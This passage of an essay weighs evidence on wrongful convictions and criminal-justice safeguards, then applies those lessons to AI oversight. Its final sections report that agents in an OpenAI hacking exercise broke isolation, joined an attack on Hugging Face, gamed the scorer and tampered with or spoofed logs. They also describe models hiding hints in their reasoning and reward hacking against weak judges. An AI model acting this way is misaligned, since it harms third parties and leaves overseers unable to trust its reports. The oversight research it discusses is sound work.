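3. A repeat violent offender who wrongly goes free commits about 1.2 more serious crimes in the three years he would have spent in prison. A first-time offender commits about a third as many.
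4. A false conviction does 2.2 units of harm: one to the prisoner, and 1.2 through the crimes of the real offender, who is still free.
5. Kaplan's formula then gives a standard of proof of 65% for repeat offenders and 85% for first-time offenders.

Laudan therefore wanted to keep proof beyond reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and to try repeat offenders under the lower standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. He accepted that this would convict more innocent people.

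By his figures, the cautious safeguard in the table also causes more harm than it prevents. If 5% of defendants are innocent, it prevents 5 × 2.2 = 11 units of harm and causes 133 × 1.2 = 160. If 20% are innocent, it prevents 44 and causes 134.

### How many guilty people go free

Findley's main reply to the second premise is that nobody can check an acquittal. DNA sometimes proves a conviction wrong, but American law forbids a second trial after an acquittal, so investigators have little reason to look for new evidence.

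Laudan relied partly on the 1960s research of Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries heard. In about 17% of the cases, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted. Laudan assumed that defendants in close cases were probably guilty. But judges had found the evidence strong in many cases that ended in exoneration, so their opinions are a poor test of guilt.

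Laudan also used verdicts from Scotland, where juries chose "not proven" in about 15% of acquittals. He read this verdict as "probably guilty" and compared the 15% with a false conviction rate of 3%. The comparison is misleading because acquittals are so much rarer than convictions. Findley cites 50 to 70 convictions for every acquittal in US federal courts. At 60 to one, there would be 6,000 convictions for every 100 acquittals. If 3% of those convictions and 15% of those acquittals were wrong, 180 innocent people would be convicted and 15 guilty people acquitted.

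Laudan's claim therefore depends on dropped charges. Prosecutors do drop cases against people they believe guilty, but Findley points out that they also drop cases because of workload, office policy or a plain lack of evidence. They may offer a plea deal instead of dropping the charges. A prosecutor who expects a 20-year sentence after trial and sees an 80% chance of winning might accept a plea for 16 years. A high standard of proof would then shorten some guilty people's sentences without freeing them.

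The 3% figure is also doubtful. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) notes that one of the studies behind it calculated a minimum for a narrow group of cases. The paper also describes a British experiment in which a second, "shadow" jury sat through real trials. The two juries disagreed in 7 of 28 cases. One of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 12.5%. The experiment can't show whether the errors were wrongful acquittals or wrongful convictions.

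### How many crimes they commit

The figure of 1.2 later crimes is an assumption. Laudan took the average number of serious crimes that violent offenders are known to have committed after release, and assumed that wrongly acquitted people would commit at least as many. Federal statistics show that police rearrested 62% of released violent prisoners within three years, but an arrest may be for a minor offence or may be mistaken. Laudan replies that most offences never lead to an arrest, so the true figure is probably higher.

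Findley objects that prison itself may make people more likely to offend later, and cites a National Research Council report which found that most studies estimate only a small crime-reducing effect from imprisonment. In 2008 Wisconsin had about 23,000 prisoners and neighbouring Minnesota about 9,000, though the two states had similar populations and nearly the same crime rates. A comparison of two states is weak evidence, but the wider research suggests that convicting more people prevents less crime than Laudan's multiplication implies.

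This objection doesn't justify the cautious safeguard in the example. If 5% of defendants are innocent, the safeguard would do more harm than good by Laudan's count unless each freed offender and each real culprit committed fewer than about 0.04 further crimes. If 20% are innocent, the threshold is about 0.2. The reoffending estimate would have to be too high by a factor of five or more to change this result, so how the harms are weighed matters more.

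### Harm the state does and harm it fails to prevent

Laudan counts a wrongful conviction as no worse for the prisoner than a violent crime is for its victim. He asks who would rather be murdered than spend 12 years in prison for a murder they didn't commit. Findley answers that murders and rapes made up only about 6% of the violent crimes in Laudan's figures. Many of the rest were robberies and assaults from which victims usually recover, and Findley thinks most people would rather suffer one of those than go to prison for something they hadn't done.

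A second reply is that the state is more responsible for harm it inflicts than for harm a criminal inflicts because the state failed to stop him. The law professor Michael Risinger made this argument in a 2010 answer to Allen and Laudan, which Findley quotes. The English reformer Samuel Romilly had made the same point two centuries earlier. When the guilty escape, he said, "the Law has merely failed", but when it punishes the innocent it "creates the very evil it was to cure".

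Paul Cassell, an American law professor and former federal judge, disagrees. He argues that modern governments have taken on a special responsibility for protecting people from crime. Findley accepts that governments have this responsibility, but compares the state to a doctor, whose first duty is to do no harm.

The distinction justifies giving the prisoner's harm some extra weight, but it doesn't determine how much. On Laudan's other figures, if 20% of defendants are innocent, the cautious safeguard breaks even when a wrongful conviction counts as much as about six serious crimes. If 5% are innocent, it has to count as much as about 31. Six seems modest for a case like that of Peter Sullivan, who spent 38 years in prison, but 31 is hard to defend when the sentence is short.

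Laudan's formula also sets no minimum standard of proof. If a defendant seemed likely to commit five more serious crimes, the standard would be 1 ÷ (1 + 5 ÷ 2.2), or 31%, and the court could convict someone who was probably innocent. Most people who reject that result already accept that courts owe the individual defendant something that a total of harms leaves out.

Koppl found a related problem in the plan to lower the standard of proof for repeat offenders. A judge who announced the lower standard would reveal the defendant's record to jurors. Jurors who then started 80% sure of guilt could convict under a 70% standard even if the evidence pointed towards innocence. The police would also have more reason to blame unsolved crimes on people with records, whose photographs they already hold. According to Findley, about 44% of people in the National Registry of Exonerations had a criminal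 record, compared with about a third of American adults.

### Crimes by offenders left free

When a court convicts the wrong person, police stop looking for the real offender. Michael Morton was wrongly convicted of murdering his wife, and the man who killed her went on to kill another woman. By the Innocence Project's count, DNA exonerations have identified about 165 real offenders, who were later convicted of 154 other violent crimes, including 36 murders. According to a 2011 study of 85 exonerations in Illinois, the real offenders committed 14 murders and 11 sexual assaults while innocent people were in prison. Robert Norris and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a year's wrongful convictions in the United States may lead to more than 41,000 further crimes, though that total depends on an assumed rate of wrongful conviction.

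The DNA cases average nearly one later conviction per real offender, but this rate isn't typical. Investigators often identify these men because their DNA is already in a database after another crime, so the most active offenders are the easiest to find. The count also leaves out unsolved crimes, which lowers it.

These crimes weaken the idea that protecting defendants always endangers the public. But sparing an innocent person prevents such crimes only if police then find the real offender, and after an acquittal they may not try. In about a third of the 2024 exonerations, no crime had happened, so there was no offender to find. A safeguard that works during the investigation, such as a properly run lineup, has an advantage over one that works at the verdict, because detectives who learn early that they have the wrong person can still follow other leads.

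### Identifications lost to reform

Steven Clark's 2012 review found that lineup reforms tended to reduce correct identifications along with false ones, challenging the belief that the reforms had no downside. Medical Xpress (2011) quotes him asking about the "exchange rate" between the two. He said research can measure how many correct identifications a reform loses for each false one it avoids, but policymakers have to decide how many they are willing to lose.

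Gary Wells, Nancy Steblay and Jennifer Dysart replied that many of the lost identifications should never have counted. Medical Xpress' *Wrongful convictions can be reduced through science, but tradeoffs exist* (2012) summarises their argument that the reforms remove identifications that came from biased instructions or an officer's cues. Critics also described some of the lost identifications as lucky guesses. In *Eyewitness Identification Reform*, Clark (2012) answered that policymakers had still not properly considered the loss.

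Both sides have a point, as the steered witnesses in the lineup section show. Removing the officer's hints cut identifications of guilty suspects from 70 to 60 in 100, and of innocent suspects from 36 to 15 in 100. If 5% of 1,000 suspects are innocent, the reform loses 95 correct identifications and avoids about ten false ones. Those 95 people are guilty, and some may attack somebody else, as Clark would stress. But those identifications came from the detective's suspicion, which the police still have and can test in other ways.

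Wells and his colleagues' argument is weaker for sequential lineups, which can lose identifications that came from real memory. Findley cites an older review in which sequential lineups cut correct identifications from about 50% to 35% and false ones from 27% to 9%. If 5% of suspects are innocent, about 16 correct identifications are lost for each false one avoided. If 20% are innocent, about three are lost. Findley emphasises that the ratio of correct to false identifications doubled, but the ROC research showed that greater caution among witnesses can raise that ratio by itself. He also notes that the Innocence Project leaves sequential lineups off its list of core reforms.

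### Cassell's estimates

In 1996 Cassell estimated how many convictions were lost because of one safeguard, the Miranda rules. He estimated that the rules had stopped about 16% of suspects from confessing and that prosecutors needed a confession in about 24% of cases, which together meant lost convictions in about 3.8% of cases. Stephen Schulhofer, another law professor, chose and adjusted the underlying studies differently and got less than 0.8%. Neither figure counts the innocent people whom the rules may have kept from confessing, so neither gives the number of convictions lost for each wrongful conviction prevented.

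In the example court, if 3% of convictions are wrongful, the cautious safeguard frees about 11 guilty people for each innocent person spared, which is close to Blackstone's ratio. But in 2018 Cassell estimated that only 0.016% to 0.062% of American convictions are wrongful. At the higher figure, the safeguard frees more than 560 guilty people for each innocent person spared.

Cassell combined an estimate of errors at trial with evidence that few known wrongful convictions came from guilty pleas. The evidence about guilty pleas is weak, because lawyers seldom reopen cases in which somebody pleaded guilty and served a short sentence. The false guilty pleas in Harris County's drug cases were discovered only because the laboratory tested the substances afterwards. Risinger, quoted by Findley, objects more broadly that error rates differ so much between kinds of case that a single national rate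 is not very informative.

In *Can We Protect the Innocent Without Freeing the Guilty?*, Cassell supports some reforms but warns that others may be "cures worse than the disease". He prefers rules that focus courts on guilt or innocence rather than procedure. According to Findley, Cassell's proposals include replacing Miranda with recorded interrogations and ending the rule that excludes evidence from illegal searches. Recording would help innocent suspects, while admitting illegally seized evidence would mostly help convict guilty ones, although it might occasionally clear someone.

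### Sorting the safeguards

In *Eyewitness Identification and the Accuracy of the Criminal Justice System*, Clark, Benjamin and colleagues recommend assessing how well a procedure tells guilty people from innocent ones separately from how bad each error is. The table separates these two questions for the main safeguards in the earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Main effect | Strength of the evidence |
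|---|---|---|
| DNA testing of preserved samples | Discrimination | Strong: the tests confirm some convictions and undo others |
| Noting a witness's confidence at the first lineup | Discrimination | Strong in laboratories, but weak protection against look-alikes |
| Blind lineups | Discrimination, with some caution | Moderate: experiments can't fully separate the two effects |
| Recording whole interrogations | Discrimination | Moderate: recordings show who supplied each detail, but nobody has counted the false confessions prevented |
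| Shielding forensic examiners | Discrimination | Moderate: experiments show bias, but not yet better casework |
| Disclosure and open files | Discrimination | Limited: the reasoning is good, but average case outcomes barely changed |
| Sequential lineups | Caution, if anything | Fairly strong that they don't improve discrimination, mixed on caution |
| Judges' warnings | Caution | Fairly strong for long warnings at the end of a trial; early teaching may do better |
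| Excluding unrecorded confessions | Caution | Strong: the rule removes true confessions along with false ones |
| Larger jury majorities | Caution | Strong: they demand more agreement without changing the evidence |

Findley says that most reforms sought by innocence organisations belong in the first group and calls them "no-loss" reforms. This is broadly right, although blind lineups do lose some correct identifications. He contrasts these reforms with proposals by the Israeli legal scholar Boaz Sangero to forbid conviction on a single piece of evidence and to raise the standard of proof, which would free more guilty people.

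Requiring corroboration makes a court more reluctant to convict if it only counts sources, but better at telling the guilty from the innocent if it checks that the sources are independent. Scottish research on dropped cases suggests that the requirement may let many guilty people go free, but nobody knows how many of the suspects in those cases were innocent.

When review commissions and conviction integrity units find new evidence, they make it easier to tell guilty people from innocent ones, but they may also help to free some who are guilty. Nobody has measured how often that happens either, though some of the DNA tests that North Carolina's commission arranged have confirmed the applicant's guilt.

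## What the legal record suggests for checking AI explanations

Several of the safeguards that best separate guilty people from innocent ones, such as recording and DNA testing, check where evidence came from, which a good story can't show. People who check AI systems have a similar problem. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write an explanation for any answer it gives. An agent, a model that can also run programs and use websites, can report what it did. A reviewer, whether a person or another model, may have little to go on except that explanation or report, which can be coherent and false.

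Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how a written explanation affects a reviewer. A small model answered 500 factual questions and got 23% right. Other models then judged each answer, once on its own and once with the reasoning the small model had written before answering. The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers that two of the judges accepted, calculated from their results.

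| Judge | What it read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Answer only | 75% | 19% | 3.9 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Answer and reasoning | 85% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer only | 91% | 29% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer and reasoning | 56% | 8% | 7.4 |

All seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning, and GLM was the worst affected. Claude, a stronger model, accepted fewer. Its ratio more than doubled, but it also rejected nearly half of the right answers. It had become more cautious, but in the bell-curve model from the first section it separated right from wrong slightly less well with the reasoning than without. When a better model wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers.

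### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Adding reviewers helps less when their verdicts are not independent. Suppose three models each accept a true explanation 60 times in 100 and a false one 15 times, like the witnesses in the corroboration section. If the reviewers are independent, the odds start even and all three accept, the odds that the explanation is true rise to 64 to 1. If the second and third each repeat the first one's verdict half the time, the odds rise to about 8 to 1. If they always repeat it, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as with one reviewer.

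This can happen even when models don't see one another's verdicts, because similar training can produce the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

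Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' errors are, on a scale where independent models score zero. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar errors. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and each judge favoured models that made mistakes like its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. The models are now old, and the results are correlations that do not show that similarity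 caused the favouritism.

A majority vote can discard many correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 91%. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted faults in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A majority vote of the judging models caught 87% of the faults, and a simple program that checked each step against rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, because the program found faults the models had missed. Using both may also raise more false alarms, so part of the gain may come from simply flagging more records.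 The benchmark's own automatic grader caught 91%, yet it passed all 38 runs in which an agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

### Logs and written reasoning

The equivalent of recording an interrogation is keeping the original instructions, the model's written reasoning and a log of every action, along with the system's final summary. The instructions show who first supplied a detail, just as a tape of the night watchman's interrogation would have shown who first mentioned the lamp.

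A model's written reasoning is often more like a signed statement than a recording of the interrogation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes 2025 experiments in which researchers put the answer in the question as a hint. The models often wrote out a derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Other researchers found models correcting a mistake in their calculations while leaving it in the written steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a reason: training rewards the right answer, which a model can reach without following the steps it writes down.

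Asking the model afterwards is no safer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a hint in a model's reasoning that led it to leave an expected item out of a list. They then asked the model why the item was missing and sorted its replies by whether they disclosed the hint, invented another reason or evaded the question.

Still, written reasoning is worth keeping. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), users' messages pressed models to abandon correct answers. When Qwen3-32B first gave in, its written reasoning still reached the right answer about half the time, so a reviewer who had the reasoning could have caught errors that the final answer hid. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length disclosed hints far more often than ordinary models, although it tested only one kind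 of hint. None of these experiments compared reviewers given full logs with reviewers given only a summary, so the claim that logs lead to better verdicts still rests on analogy.

### Evidence before the explanation

A reviewer of AI work could borrow sequential unmasking from fingerprint laboratories by checking the evidence and recording a verdict before reading the AI's explanation.

More experiments have tested withholding the AI's account than have tested this order. The weaker judges in Tu and colleagues' study did better without the reasoning. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of tutoring decisions, found something similar in people. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 76%, significantly more often than people who saw no suggestion. Adding reasons to the advice doesn't clearly help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*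 (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but there was no sign that they helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

Looking for evidence after seeing an answer can make a reviewer's judgment worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI system's answers and let them research the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, much as the German judges who had read the investigation file were more likely to convict. The full procedure, in which a reviewer commits to a verdict, reads the explanation and then logs any change, would show how much the explanation contributed. The case for using it with AI still rests mostly on analogy with the law.

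Planting known errors is a well-tested method, and it is easier with AI than in Houston's laboratory, where staff had to invent crimes and disguise their handwriting. The clinical study used this method. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a test in which the best models of late 2025 identified at most 39% of 713 errors inserted into scientific papers, even with ten guesses per paper. Newer models may do better, and a laboratory can repeat the test on whichever reviewer it uses.

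### An opponent for the explanation

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with one model arguing for a single answer, which may be wrong. Experiments published by 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and gave mixed results otherwise.

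The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing the arguments in two newer studies. The 2025 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and the others come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

| Judges and subject | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, claims about COVID-19 (2025) | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
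| People, little-known science and technology (2026) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same topics (2026) | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

Debate helped people in both studies. The gain in the 2026 study looks larger than it is, because the debate group started out less accurate than random guessing. With about 100 people in each condition, the final gap between 58% and 49% could be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while several others hardly changed.

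Carro and colleagues also tested panels. People did best when they voted separately after the debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion did not help. Panels of identical AI judges did worse when they had to agree, and members in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Developers who use several AI reviewers should therefore mix models and collect their votes before any discussion.

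An opponent seems to help only if it knows something that the judge doesn't, though the evidence here is too limited to establish a rule. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker one judged it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic helped judges accept fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This is encouraging for procedures like Dutch organised contradiction, which prosecutors found too slow.

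### Outsiders inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices.

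Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. Some also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A log stored where the agents can't write to it is the equivalent of the sealed master copy of an English police interview.

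The investigators asked why the agents had behaved this way, as a sentinel event review would, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and trace the serious ones back to the training that produced the behaviour, ideally with independent investigators. This first attempt was small, taking six days and mostly covering a one-week period that OpenAI had defined. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's statement that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

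In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to place outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors. England's review commission can order the police to hand over a file, but these evaluators see only what the companies agree to show them.

The terms are still developing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can have certain categories of information redacted. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group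 of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

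One investigation and a set of pledges are too little evidence to tell whether outside review catches more errors in AI. The right to see evidence is also not enough, since nobody obtained the police file in Andrew Malkinson's case. If an agreement required evaluators to collect the original logs in every serious incident, their review would depend less on their first impression.

### Where the analogy fails

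A court cannot repeat the event it is judging, but a developer can give a model the same task thousands of times, remove a suspected hint and see whether the answer changes. Where a task has a checkable answer, the developer can also count how often a reviewer accepts right and wrong answers, and how often two reviewers misjudge the same answer. Almost nobody can measure these rates for real trials. Reruns are still tests, though, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research on how hard it is to be sure that results hold outside the test setting. Tasks without a checkable answer, such as judging a research plan, remain closer to a trial.

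Rejecting a true AI explanation also does less harm than a wrongful conviction, because the developer usually loses only time and money, while a wrongful conviction can imprison someone for decades. A reviewer who would be too suspicious to serve on a jury might therefore be suitable for checking an AI system that controls something dangerous.

Training makes the AI problem harder because developers can train a model on millions of a judge's verdicts, whereas suspects seldom face the same detective often enough to learn what he believes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions while fewer were correct. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised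 peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The critics learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs they won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections, which the judge favoured, until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues could see all this only because they had the correct answers and had kept them out of the main training runs. A developer who trains a model against a reviewer needs another check that is never used in training.
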